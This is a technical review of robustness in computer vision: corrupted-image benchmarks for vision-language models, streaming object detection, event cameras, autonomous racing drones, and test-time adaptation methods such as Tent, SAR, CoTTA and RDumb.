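*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied the approach of ImageNet-C to 11 open vision-language models from four families. It altered the pictures in 133 ways, using 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven with no strength levels, such as turning the picture upside down. Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which tests general perception and reasoning, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level knowledge.

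They also ran each test without pictures, which lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models can often answer from the text. Small losses from altered pictures on MMMU-Pro are therefore weak evidence of robust vision. One model, the smallest Qwen3-VL, scored slightly higher on average on MMMU-Pro with altered pictures than with clean ones.

On MMBench, most mild alterations lowered scores by a point or less, but a few alterations lowered them far more. Strong upsampling, which recomputes the picture at a higher resolution by estimating the values between pixels, did the most damage. It lowered scores by up to 34 points and removed about two-thirds of the benefit of having a picture. Strong elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, removed just over half. How bad a picture looks to a person was a poor guide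 to how much scores fell. Severe darkening lowered them by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest level of glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1 points, more than its stronger levels did.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that warping, scrambling and resampling do more harm than darkening because they change the arrangement of pixels within each patch, so the encoder receives patches unlike those in its training data. Darkening a picture leaves that arrangement intact. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the encoder. If it is right, ordinary software that resizes pictures before they reach the model is a greater risk in practice than fog.

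Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. These figures probably overstate the models' weakness, because the researchers left the questions and answers unchanged. If a question is about which object is on the left, or what colour a car is, altering the picture may change the right answer.

The number of parameters did not predict which models would stay accurate on altered pictures. In the table, a severe failure is an alteration that lowers a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its value on clean pictures.

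| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy on clean MMBench pictures | Largest drop (points) | Severe failures (share of 133 alterations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 88.4% | 26.3 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30 | 90.7% | 29.4 | 3.8% |
| Molmo2 | 4 | 88.5% | 33.1 | 4.5% |
| Molmo2 | 8 | 88.4% | 33.9 | 4.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 4 | 86.3% | 30.5 | 9.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 14 | 86.6% | 29.4 | 9.0% |
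| Gemma 3 | 12 | 85.3% | 32.1 | 8.3% |

Models from the same family resemble each other more than models of the same size do, which suggests that the encoder and the training data explain the resemblance. The larger Qwen model has a mean corruption error (the ImageNet-C measure) of 62.9%, against 77.5% for the smaller one, with Gemma as the reference at 100%. Nearly all of that difference comes from accuracy on clean images, where the two Qwen models make 63% and 79% as many errors as Gemma. Corrupting the images barely changes these ratios.

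The range of sizes is narrow, however, and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The results show that going from 4 to 14 billion parameters does not by itself make a model more robust, but they are not evidence about the much larger models that score highest on the other tests.

### Compressed models for small devices

A phone, drone or car may have to run a model on its own hardware. Developers then use a small model or compress a larger one, for example by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a compressed model with a small one. The compressed model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has about 7.6 billion parameters stored in 4 bits each and needs about 4.5 gigabytes of memory. The small model, SmolVLM2-500M, has about half a billion parameters stored in 16 bits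 each and needs about 1 gigabyte.

On 2,000 ordinary questions about photographs, the larger model got 55.6% right and the smaller one 47.8%. Erol then blurred 100 pictures that both had handled correctly, and each model got three of them wrong. Three errors each are too few to show that the two models are equally robust.

The two models differed more on a test that used undamaged images. Each question suggested that an object in the picture was absent, so the correct reply was "no". On one of the two datasets, the small model wrongly agreed every time, and the larger one did so 14% of the time. A driver who asks such a model whether the road is free of cyclists could get a dangerous answer even when the picture is clear.

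The larger model's weak point was calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Erol computed confidence from the probabilities of the words in each answer. The model was about 99.9% confident on nearly all of the ordinary questions but got almost half of them wrong. A system that referred only low-confidence answers to a person would have referred almost none of those errors. The two models differ in size, precision and design, so the comparison cannot show which of these explains the differences in their results. Erol also ran the larger model at 16 bits and attributed three points of its sensitivity to blur to the 4-bit compression.

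### Robots that act on what they see

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and produces robot movements. Developers usually build one by training a vision-language model further on recordings of robots. These recordings are far less varied than pictures from the web. A laboratory may film a task from only one angle, so the model can learn to use the angle as a shortcut for identifying the task.

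Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in simulation in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. During training, a robot saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. The researchers then swapped the two views. An ordinary policy (a model that chooses actions) never completed the task in its instructions. It scored 0.73 for carrying out the tasks that had gone with that camera angle in training, where 1 would mean always doing so.

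Their remedy, DILL, adapts the contrastive training that CLIP uses. One encoder learns to give similar vectors to the same stretch of robot video under different visual conditions, such as a new viewpoint or background. A second encoder learns to give similar vectors to different stretches under the same conditions. A penalty keeps the two kinds of information separate. The robot's policy then learns to predict the first encoder's vector for the next moments of the task and to choose its movements partly from that prediction. With the views swapped, DILL completed 58% of the tasks, and its score for following the camera angle fell to 0.05.

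The researchers also used LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, background or image noise in simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Policy | Unchanged scene | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 14.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.5% | 1.8% | 69.0% | 81.0% | 21.2% | 43.3% |
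| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |
| DILL's base policy, same augmented data | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |

DILL averages 11.4 points more than OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest policy from other groups. DILL's training data already included these kinds of change, with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and image quality. But the base policy trained on the same data averaged only 38.2%, so the altered data alone did not produce the result.

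The average also gives each kind of change equal weight, which favours DILL. DILL's lead comes entirely from camera changes and noise. OpenVLA-OFT does better under new lighting and much better against new backgrounds, and it completes 95.3% of the tasks in unchanged scenes, compared with DILL's 81.6%. OpenVLA-OFT would be the better choice for a robot with a firmly fixed camera and a clean image.

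## Detecting objects on a deadline, from the streaming benchmark to racing drones

The image tests described so far set no limit on how long a model could take to answer. Papers on object detectors usually report accuracy on stored pictures and average running time as separate numbers, and a developer picks the most accurate detector that seems fast enough. Those two numbers aren't enough to predict how well a detector will work on live video, because how much a delay reduces accuracy also depends on how fast objects move across the picture, how large they are and when each answer becomes available.

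An average can also hide occasional long delays, a problem that *Input Resolution Matters* (2026) examines. A detector that takes 25 ms on nine frames out of ten and 70 ms on the tenth averages 29.5 ms. That is shorter than the 33 ms between frames of a 30-frames-per-second camera, but one frame in ten still overruns. The paper models the total delay as the sum of three random delays, for preparing the image, running the network and processing its output. It treats them as independent, which simplifies the calculation but would understate the longest delays if, for example, a crowded scene slowed two steps at once.

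### Scoring the latest finished answer

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) combines accuracy and delay in a single measure, streaming accuracy. Its benchmark plays a video at normal speed while the detector runs. Each time a frame arrives, the benchmark compares the objects in that frame with the latest detections the detector has finished.

Let yᵢ be the true scene at time tᵢ, when frame i arrives, and let ŷⱼ be the detector's j-th answer, finished at time sⱼ. The latest answer available at time t has the number

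φ(t) = the largest j for which sⱼ < t

The streaming score is the ordinary accuracy score, computed over all T frames on the pairs

(y₁, ŷ_φ(t₁)), …, (y_T, ŷ_φ(t_T))

The timeline below is for a 30-frames-per-second camera and a detector that needs 100 ms per frame and always starts on the newest one.

| Time | Frame arriving | Detector | Latest finished answer | Age of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
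| 0 ms | 0 | starts on frame 0 | none | – |
| 33 ms | 1 | busy | none | – |
| 67 ms | 2 | busy | none | – |
| 100 ms | 3 | finishes frame 0, starts on frame 3 | none | – |
| 133 ms | 4 | busy | frame 0 | 133 ms |
| 167 ms | 5 | busy | frame 0 | 167 ms |
| 200 ms | 6 | finishes frame 3, starts on frame 6 | frame 0 | 200 ms |
| 233 ms | 7 | busy | frame 3 | 133 ms |

An answer that is ready exactly when a frame arrives counts only from the next frame, because sⱼ must be less than t.

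Although the detector takes 100 ms, its answers are 133 to 200 ms old when the benchmark scores them. A car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) has moved 2 metres by the time an answer is ready and 4 metres by the time the next answer replaces it. For a detector that takes 300 ms, the distances are 6 and 12 metres.

The benchmark scores detectors by average precision (AP), on a scale from 0 to 100, which is higher when they find more objects with fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough, and overlap is usually measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a box 100 pixels wide is 20 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%, which passes a 50% threshold but not a 75% one. For a box 30 pixels wide, the same shift leaves an overlap of 10/50, or 20%, which fails both. Delay therefore lowers the score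 most for small objects, which are often the distant ones that a fast car needs to detect early.

### Slow, fast and in-between detectors

Li and colleagues built Argoverse-HD from street videos of two US cities, filmed at 30 frames per second for the Argoverse driving dataset. In every frame, they added boxes around objects from eight classes, including people, cars and stop signs. The 24 test videos last 15 to 30 seconds each and contain about 15,000 frames in total. The detectors were trained on ordinary photographs and ran on a single graphics card.

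| Detector | Picture size (width and height) | Time per frame | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTC, scored offline | full | 700.5 ms | 38.0 |
| HTC, streaming | full | 700.5 ms | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet, streaming | one fifth | 31.2 ms | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, streaming | half | 56.7 ms | 12.0 |

HTC, the most accurate detector offline, lost more than four-fifths of its score in the streaming test, and its AP on small objects fell from 17.0 to 0.9. RetinaNet kept up with the camera, which is a common rule for choosing a live-video detector, but only with images shrunk to a fifth of their width and height, and it then found almost no small or medium-sized objects. Mask R-CNN scored about twice as much as either of them in the streaming test, although it was too slow to process every frame and had scored only 30.6 offline at full resolution.

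Part of the delay came from outside the network, because standard software resized each picture on the computer's main processor. Moving that step to the graphics card saved Mask R-CNN 21 ms per frame and raised its AP from 10.6 to 12.0.

Making the detector wait produced a more surprising gain. Suppose a detector takes 60 ms per frame and finishes its first frame at 60 ms. The newest frame arrived at 33 ms, so it is 27 ms old. If the detector starts on it at once, it finishes at 120 ms with an answer that is 87 ms old. If it waits 7 ms for the next frame, it finishes at 127 ms with an answer that is 60 ms old. Both answers are ready before the benchmark's next comparison at 133 ms, so waiting gives a fresher answer for that comparison.

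The rule that Li and colleagues derived from this counts time in frames. Let s be the current time, r the detector's running time, and τ(t) the part of t after the decimal point. The detector should wait if

τ(s + r) < τ(s)

In the example, s and r are both 1.8 frames. τ(s) is 0.8 and τ(s + r) is 0.6, so the detector waits. The rule raised Mask R-CNN's AP from 12.0 to 13.0.

### Forecasting where objects are now

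A finished answer is always out of date, so the way to improve it further is to predict how the scene has changed since the camera took the picture. Li and colleagues did this without changing the detector:

1. When the detector finishes a frame, link each new box to the box from the previous answer that it overlaps most.
2. Use the linked boxes to update an estimate of each object's position and velocity.
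3. Just before each comparison, move every box to where the object should be by then.

In the timeline above, suppose a car's box is centred on pixel 600 in frame 0 and on pixel 630 in frame 3, so it moves 0.3 pixels per millisecond. At 233 ms, the latest finished answer is from frame 3 and puts the car at pixel 630. The forecast adds the movement over the 133 ms since that frame, 133 × 0.3 or about 40 pixels, and puts the car at pixel 670.

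Detections are noisy, so the second step uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with measurements:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the prediction. Li and colleagues adapted the filter to predict at every frame but correct its prediction only when the detector produces a new result. The linking and forecasting together take less than 2 ms.

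Forecasting raised the AP from 13.0 to 16.7 and changed which detector was best. Because the forecast made up for some of the delay, Mask R-CNN could use larger images and take 93 ms per frame, which raised the AP to 17.8. Across 80 combinations of detector, image size and hardware, waiting and forecasting improved the AP by an average of 33%.

With a simulated unlimited number of graphics cards, the best score was 20.3, only a little over half of HTC's offline score. Li and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is fundamental, whatever the hardware. That goes too far, because extra cards let a system start on every frame but don't shorten the time each frame takes, whereas a faster card would.

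This kind of forecasting also needs at least two detections of an object. If a pedestrian first appears in frame 3 of the timeline, the detector reports her at 200 ms and then at 300 ms, from frame 6. The forecaster can't extrapolate her velocity until that second report, and the forecast will be wrong if she stops or turns in the meantime.

### Detectors that learn to predict

*Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) moved forecasting into the detector. The method works when the detector finishes each frame before the next one arrives, because the benchmark then always compares its output with the next frame. For example, if detection takes 20 ms, the output for the frame at 0 ms is ready at 20 ms and is compared with the frame at 33 ms. The network, StreamYOLO, therefore takes the previous and current frames as input and is trained to predict the boxes in the next one.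 With two frames, it can use visual evidence of motion that a box alone doesn't contain.

*StreamYOLO* (2022), a longer version of the paper, compares detectors at several picture sizes. Larger pictures did not widen the gap between offline and streaming scores for a detector that finished each frame before the next arrived. A slower detector skips frames, so its detections fall further behind the live video.

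Always predicting one frame ahead is a weakness when the running time varies. If StreamYOLO takes 40 ms because the computer is busy, the first comparison is at 67 ms, two frames after the picture, but the network has predicted only one frame ahead. *DaDe* (2022) warns that the system can then collapse. Its detector chooses how far ahead to predict based on how long it took on earlier frames. Transtreaming (2025) predicts several future frames and selects the one that best matches the time when the answer is ready, according to a summary in *4DSegStreamer* (2025). Such methods reduce the harm from a variable delay, but prediction still gets harder as the delay grows. Any extra computation per image, including adapting a model during use, adds to the delay.

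In 2023, the ASAP benchmark extended streaming evaluation to camera-based 3D detection, in which a model estimates each object's position in metres as well as finding it in the picture. Most such detectors then took more than 300 ms, in which a car at 20 metres per second moves 6 metres, more than its own length. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, offers another way to save time. *4DSegStreamer* describes some systems that process each slice of a laser sweep as it arrives instead of waiting for the full sweep.

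Faster detectors remove only part of the delay in a complete vehicle. In the automated vehicle that He and Shi measured, most of the delay came from passing data between programs. Vision and planning together took 153 ms, about half the time ASAP reported for most 3D detectors alone, though on different hardware and software.

### Cameras that report changes

Some delay occurs before any computation starts. Cameras in driver assistance systems take 30 to 45 pictures a second, so they record nothing new for 22 to 33 ms between pictures. *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras* (Gehrig and Scaramuzza, 2024) defines perceptual latency as the time from a change in the scene to its readout from the sensor. If the system needs several pictures to reliably detect a poorly lit or half-hidden pedestrian, the decision can take 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A faster camera shortens this delay but produces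 much more data.

An event camera has no frames. Each pixel works on its own and sends a signal, called an event, when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by more than a threshold C:

|log I(t) − log I(t − Δt)| > C

Here I(t) is the brightness at time t, and Δt is the time since the pixel's last event. With C = 0.2, a pixel sends an event when it becomes about 22% brighter or 18% darker. The event contains the pixel's position, the time and the direction of the change. Because the threshold is a ratio, it works the same way in deep shade and full sun.

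*Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a review, reports that event cameras have a time resolution of 1 to 10 microseconds and a dynamic range of 120 to 140 decibels, meaning that the brightest part of a scene can be at least a million times as bright as the darkest. An ordinary camera has a range of about 60 decibels, or a thousand to one. The main drawback of an event camera is that it doesn't measure brightness itself. If neither the camera nor the scene moves, it records almost nothing.

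Gehrig and Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary camera that takes 20 pictures a second. A conventional network finds objects in each picture. A second network uses the first network's results to update the boxes around them as events arrive during the 50 ms before the next picture. Each event changes only a small part of the second network's calculation, so it can reuse most of its earlier results.

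Over those 50 ms, mean average precision fell by 10.8 points when the system used pictures alone and kept the boxes in place. Moving the boxes in a straight line reduced the loss to 6.4 points. With events, mean average precision rose by 0.7 points. The combined system had a perceptual latency of 0.2 ms, the same as a camera taking 5,000 pictures a second, but needed only 4% more bandwidth than one taking 45.

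The comparison with a 5,000-picture-per-second camera covers only the sensor and excludes computing time. The method needs about 10,000 times fewer calculations than comparable ones, but it ran only 3.7 times as fast on existing hardware. The accuracy test also left out scenes in which objects appeared or disappeared between pictures, because the researchers had to estimate the true bounding boxes for those intervals. The figures are therefore good evidence that events help to follow objects already in view. The strongest evidence for objects that appear suddenly, such as a pedestrian stepping out, is a set of example scenes in which the system detected them before the next picture.

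*Bend the Clock* (2026) combines event cameras with forecasting. Its system, ChronoFuse, uses past events to predict directly where the bounding boxes will be when it finishes computing. Earlier methods predicted future events and then ran a detector on them, which took more time and carried prediction errors into the boxes.

### Drones that beat human champions

Racing drones show that computer vision can be fast enough to guide high-speed flight. In first-person-view racing, human pilots wear headsets showing the view from the drone's camera and steer the drone through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies such a course using its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer.

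Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise, on a seven-gate course with 75-metre laps. It won 15 of 25 races, including most of those against each pilot, and its best race time was half a second faster than the best human time. Swift lost four races because it hit the opponent, four because it hit a gate, and two because it was slower.

One of Swift's advantages was low latency. It took 40 ms to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with an average of 220 ms for expert pilots. At 22 metres per second, roughly Swift's top speed, a drone flies 0.9 metres in 40 ms and 4.8 metres in 220 ms. Swift also had motion sensors, while the pilots, who were on the ground, could not feel their drones accelerate. But the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second.

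A drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition run by independent organisers in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked with one ordinary camera and a motion sensor. The drone reached 28.2 metres per second (about 102 km/h) and beat three former world champions in knockout races. Its best time for two laps of 11 gates was 16.56 seconds, while the two human pilots who raced for third place took 19.1 and 19.7 seconds. The official results list no finishing time for any of the drone's three opponents in their races against it, or for either drone in the final. The win therefore depended on staying in the air as well as on speed.

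Other teams were far behind. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a system that won podium places at the same championship and reached a top speed of 43 km/h in the solo time trial.

### Why a known course makes speed possible

The detectors in the streaming benchmark had to find people and vehicles that moved on their own, whereas a racing drone mainly has to locate itself relative to fixed gates. Swift's network finds the corners of a gate in the image, and the system uses geometry to calculate the drone's position from those corners and the gate's position on a map of the course. A Kalman filter combines the result with an estimate of the drone's movement.

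This arrangement makes a delayed picture much less harmful. A picture from 40 ms ago still gives the correct position of the gate, so the drone only has to correct for its own movement since then. MonoRace's sensor measures acceleration 1,000 times a second and its camera takes 90 pictures a second, so there are about 11 measurements between pictures. A car can correct for its own movement in the same way when it passes parked vehicles, but it has no onboard sensor that measures how a cyclist ahead has moved in the last 40 ms.

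The map also saves computation. MonoRace uses it to predict where the next gates will appear and crops the picture to that area, shrinking the picture first only if the gates are close. On its three fastest successful flights, this method found 36% more gate corners than shrinking the whole picture to the same size. It avoids the loss of detail that made RetinaNet miss small objects in the streaming benchmark, but it only works when the system can predict where to look. Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reported that MonoRace flew without a preloaded map of the course, but Bahnam and colleagues describe a map of the gates as part of the system.

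Both teams trained their drones' controllers in simulators by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. Swift's controller received rewards for getting closer to the next gate and for keeping it in the camera's view, and a penalty for crashing. The initial training took 50 minutes on one computer. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, with external cameras measuring the drone's true position. They used the recording to model how the real drone's movements and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's, then added those differences to the simulation and continued training.

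That short recording was important. In simulated tests with realistic flight physics or realistic errors in position, Swift's controller succeeded, while three others failed to complete a single lap. This comparison favoured Swift because the other controllers had no access to the recording. When the researchers gave them the same model of position errors, all three others improved, but only Swift's reliably finished the course.

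MonoRace had no external cameras. It randomly varied the simulated drone's physical properties, most by 40% or more, so that the controller would tolerate differences between the simulated and real drones. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator left out the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes.

The same combination of map, motion sensor and flight model kept MonoRace in the air when its camera failed for short periods. During hard manoeuvres, electrical interference from a bent cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images on ten recorded flights. On one flight, the drone completed both laps with half of its images corrupted. On another, with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

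### Changes that defeated the drones

Even on a familiar course, the drones were not very reliable. MonoRace's most dependable controller completed 88% of 43 flights, though Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hardware and development work. The controller that won the solo time trial completed five of its seven flights. Both crashes happened when the drone accelerated beyond the range of its motion sensor. The developers then changed the system to use its flight model's predicted accelerations whenever the sensor reached its limit, and it completed the remaining three flights.

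Changes in what the camera sees are a harder problem. Kaufmann and colleagues say that Swift can fail if the course looks different than it did in training, for example under different lighting, while human pilots cope well. MonoRace depends on rectangular gates. It also could not detect other drones, and in a race between four AI drones it flew into one it was about to lap.

Several of these weaknesses appeared again in January 2026, at the next Abu Dhabi championship. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the fastest AI drone, from TII Racing, flew a lap in 12.03 seconds. But the human champion MinChan Kim beat it five races to four in a best-of-nine final. According to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, the AI drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover.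 Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher with the team, said Kim had also crashed during the final but was able to carry on. She added that unfamiliar lighting can disturb the drone's camera, and turbulence from a nearby drone can disturb its sensors until it loses control. In a race of four AI drones at the same event, two hit gates almost immediately and a third spun off course.

At the California semi-final of the 2026 AI Grand Prix, a competition founded by the defence company Anduril, no team knew in advance exactly where the gates would be. Every team used the same drone with a single camera. Brejlová interviewed the Czech team Remānguys for *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*. Their drone looked for one gate, flew carefully through it and only then searched for the next. It finished ninth of 15 and qualified for the final. One of the team's developers described a rival drone that took off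 at full speed and crashed into the first gate. Two flights described by one competing team don't show how fast the best teams can fly without a map.

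## Tent and other methods that adapt a model during use

Unfamiliar lighting can make a racing drone fail, and no developer can collect labelled images of every kind of light in advance. Test-time adaptation tries to correct for new conditions like these by updating a trained model during use, based on the unlabelled images it receives. The best-known method is Tent, short for "test entropy". Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) designed it for users who have a model but neither labels for the new images nor the original training data, which a developer may keep private.

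### Two changes to a normalisation layer

Inside a vision network, each layer produces many channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that record how strongly some feature, such as a vertical edge, appears at each place in the picture. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep these numbers in a standard range. For a channel value x, the layer computes

output = γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

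Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and the scale γ and shift β are parameters learned in training. In ordinary use, μ and σ stay fixed at their values from the training data.

Suppose an edge channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and fog halves all its values. A strong edge that gave 3 in clear weather now gives 1.5. Normalised with the training statistics, its value drops from (3 − 2)/1 = 1 to (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5, so the next layer receives the value of a weak edge. In foggy pictures, the channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and normalising with these statistics restores the edge's value to (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1.

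Tent's first step is therefore to discard the training statistics and compute μ and σ from each incoming batch of pictures (64 at a time in the ImageNet experiments). Other researchers had proposed this step on its own. The second step adjusts γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, to lower the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. If the model gives the C classes probabilities p₁ to p_C, the entropy is

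H = −[p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C]

With two classes and natural logarithms, a prediction of 60% cyclist and 40% pedestrian has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for an even split. At 90% and 10% the entropy is 0.33, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.06. After making predictions for a batch, Tent adjusts γ and β slightly to lower the batch's average entropy, then uses the updated model for the next batch.

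The formula doesn't use correct labels, but it can still help because confident predictions are more often correct. Because all images in the batch share the same γ and β, an adjustment that makes many correct predictions more confident may also correct some of the uncertain ones.

The gains were large by the standards of 2020. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of small damaged photographs in 100 classes, the unadapted model got 67.2% wrong at the most severe level. Re-estimating the statistics cut the error to 42.6%, and Tent cut it to 37.3%, so the simpler first step produced most of the improvement. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all levels of damage, the error was 49.9% with new statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent, compared with 47.4% for the best previously published combination of special training methods.

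Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues also reported failures. Tent did not improve results on ImageNetV2, presumably because new photographs of the same kind have channel statistics similar to those of the old ones. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised the model's error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Confident and wrong

A prediction of 10% cyclist and 90% pedestrian has the same entropy as the reverse. If the picture shows a cyclist and the model starts at 40% cyclist and 60% pedestrian, lowering the entropy pushes it towards the wrong answer. A model that labels every picture "pedestrian" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible.

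*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that Tent can reach this state under ordinary conditions. The paper tested batches of a single picture, streams that mixed many kinds of damage, and streams sorted by class. All three distort the batch statistics. Suppose a channel gives 5 for stripes and 1 otherwise. In a batch of only zebras, the mean is 5, so normalisation turns every zebra's value into 0 and removes the evidence of stripes.

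The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at the most severe level. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation. The vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network, uses layer normalisation, which computes its statistics from each picture separately, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

| Incoming pictures | ResNet-50, unadapted | ResNet-50, Tent | ViT, unadapted | ViT, Tent | ViT, SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
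| One at a time | 18.0% | 0.1% | 29.9% | 47.7% | 56.3% |
| 15 kinds of damage mixed | 18.0% | 2.3% | 29.9% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| Sorted by class | 18.0% | 2.1% | 29.9% | 47.3% | 58.0% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives an accuracy of 0.1%. The transformer did much better, but its accuracy still collapsed on some kinds of damage. For example, Tent lowered it from 6.7% to 1.4% on pictures with shot noise that were sorted by class.

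In a similar network, Niu and colleagues watched a collapse as it happened. The gradient, which sets the size of each update, suddenly grew and then fell to almost zero as the network began to give every picture the same label. Their remedy, SAR, has three parts:

- It skips pictures whose entropy is above 0.4 × log 1,000, or about 2.8, because many of them produce large and unreliable updates.
- For the remaining pictures, it lowers the highest entropy found within a small distance of the current parameters, instead of the entropy at the parameters themselves. This steers the model to a region where one bad update does little harm.
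- It tracks a moving average of the entropy and restores the original parameters if the average becomes suspiciously low.

The third part mattered most where the other two failed. For the transformer on snowy pictures, it raised accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1%. SAR doesn't always help. On a ResNet-50 with a different normalisation layer, it raised average accuracy on the sorted stream from 30.6% to 37.2% but lowered accuracy on snow from 40.4% to 23.9%. A follow-up, *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), adds constraints on the network's internal features to prevent the same kind of collapse.

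### Errors that accumulate

Even with large, well-mixed batches, a model that learns from its own predictions reinforces its errors, because each wrong prediction makes similar ones more likely. Changes that suit the current pictures can also erase what the model learned in training. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran Tent through the 15 kinds of damage in CIFAR-100-C one after another, without resetting the model in between. Its error was 37.2% on the first kind and 90.4% on the last, where the unadapted model's error was 41.2%.

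Their alternative, CoTTA, keeps two copies of the model. A "student" learns from each batch, and a "teacher" supplies both the answers and the targets from which the student learns. The teacher's parameters θ′ follow the student's parameters θ slowly:

new θ′ = α × old θ′ + (1 − α) × θ

With α close to 1, one bad batch barely changes the teacher. When the original model has low confidence in a picture, the teacher averages its predictions over many altered copies of that picture (32 in the CIFAR experiments). CoTTA also resets a random 1% of the student's parameters to their original values at every step, so about 63% of the parameters are reset at least once over 100 steps. On the same stream, CoTTA's error averaged 32.5%, compared with 60.9% for Tent and 35.4% for new statistics alone.

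A second test ran a street-scene segmentation model, trained mostly on pictures taken in good conditions, on 400 pictures each of fog, night, rain and snow, and repeated this cycle ten times. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. At night, Tent's score fell from 40.2% in the first cycle to 29.8% in the tenth, while CoTTA's barely changed, from 41.2% to 41.0%. The unadapted model scored 40.3% at night in every cycle. CoTTA improved on it by less than one point at night and by about two points over all conditions.

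### Resetting every thousand steps

A camera taking 30 pictures a second would record forty rounds of 400 pictures in only about nine minutes. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built streams of 7.5 million pictures, ten times as long as the longest ImageNet streams in use. Each picture has two kinds of damage, and one fades over the stream while the other grows, much as fog might turn to rain. They set the strength of the damage so that an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy would stay at about 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the stream. On earlier streams, the difficulty jumped whenever the kind of damage changed, which made a slow decline in accuracy hard to see.

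They also tested RDumb, a simple remedy that adapts the model with ETA and restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps. ETA is a version of Tent that ignores uncertain predictions and those that resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA adds a penalty to ETA for moving the parameters away from their original values.

| Method | Earlier benchmark (750,000 pictures) | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
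|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the medium and hard streams, every earlier method that updates parameters except EATA did worse than the unadapted model. On a vision transformer, EATA also did worse, scoring 38.5% on the medium stream against 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. Press and colleagues did not test SAR, which has its own reset.

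ETA is the most worrying case for a developer because it looked stable on the earlier benchmark, where it beat every method except RDumb, but its accuracy fell to about 1% on a longer stream of similar difficulty. The network's weights grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed, so their size was not a useful warning.

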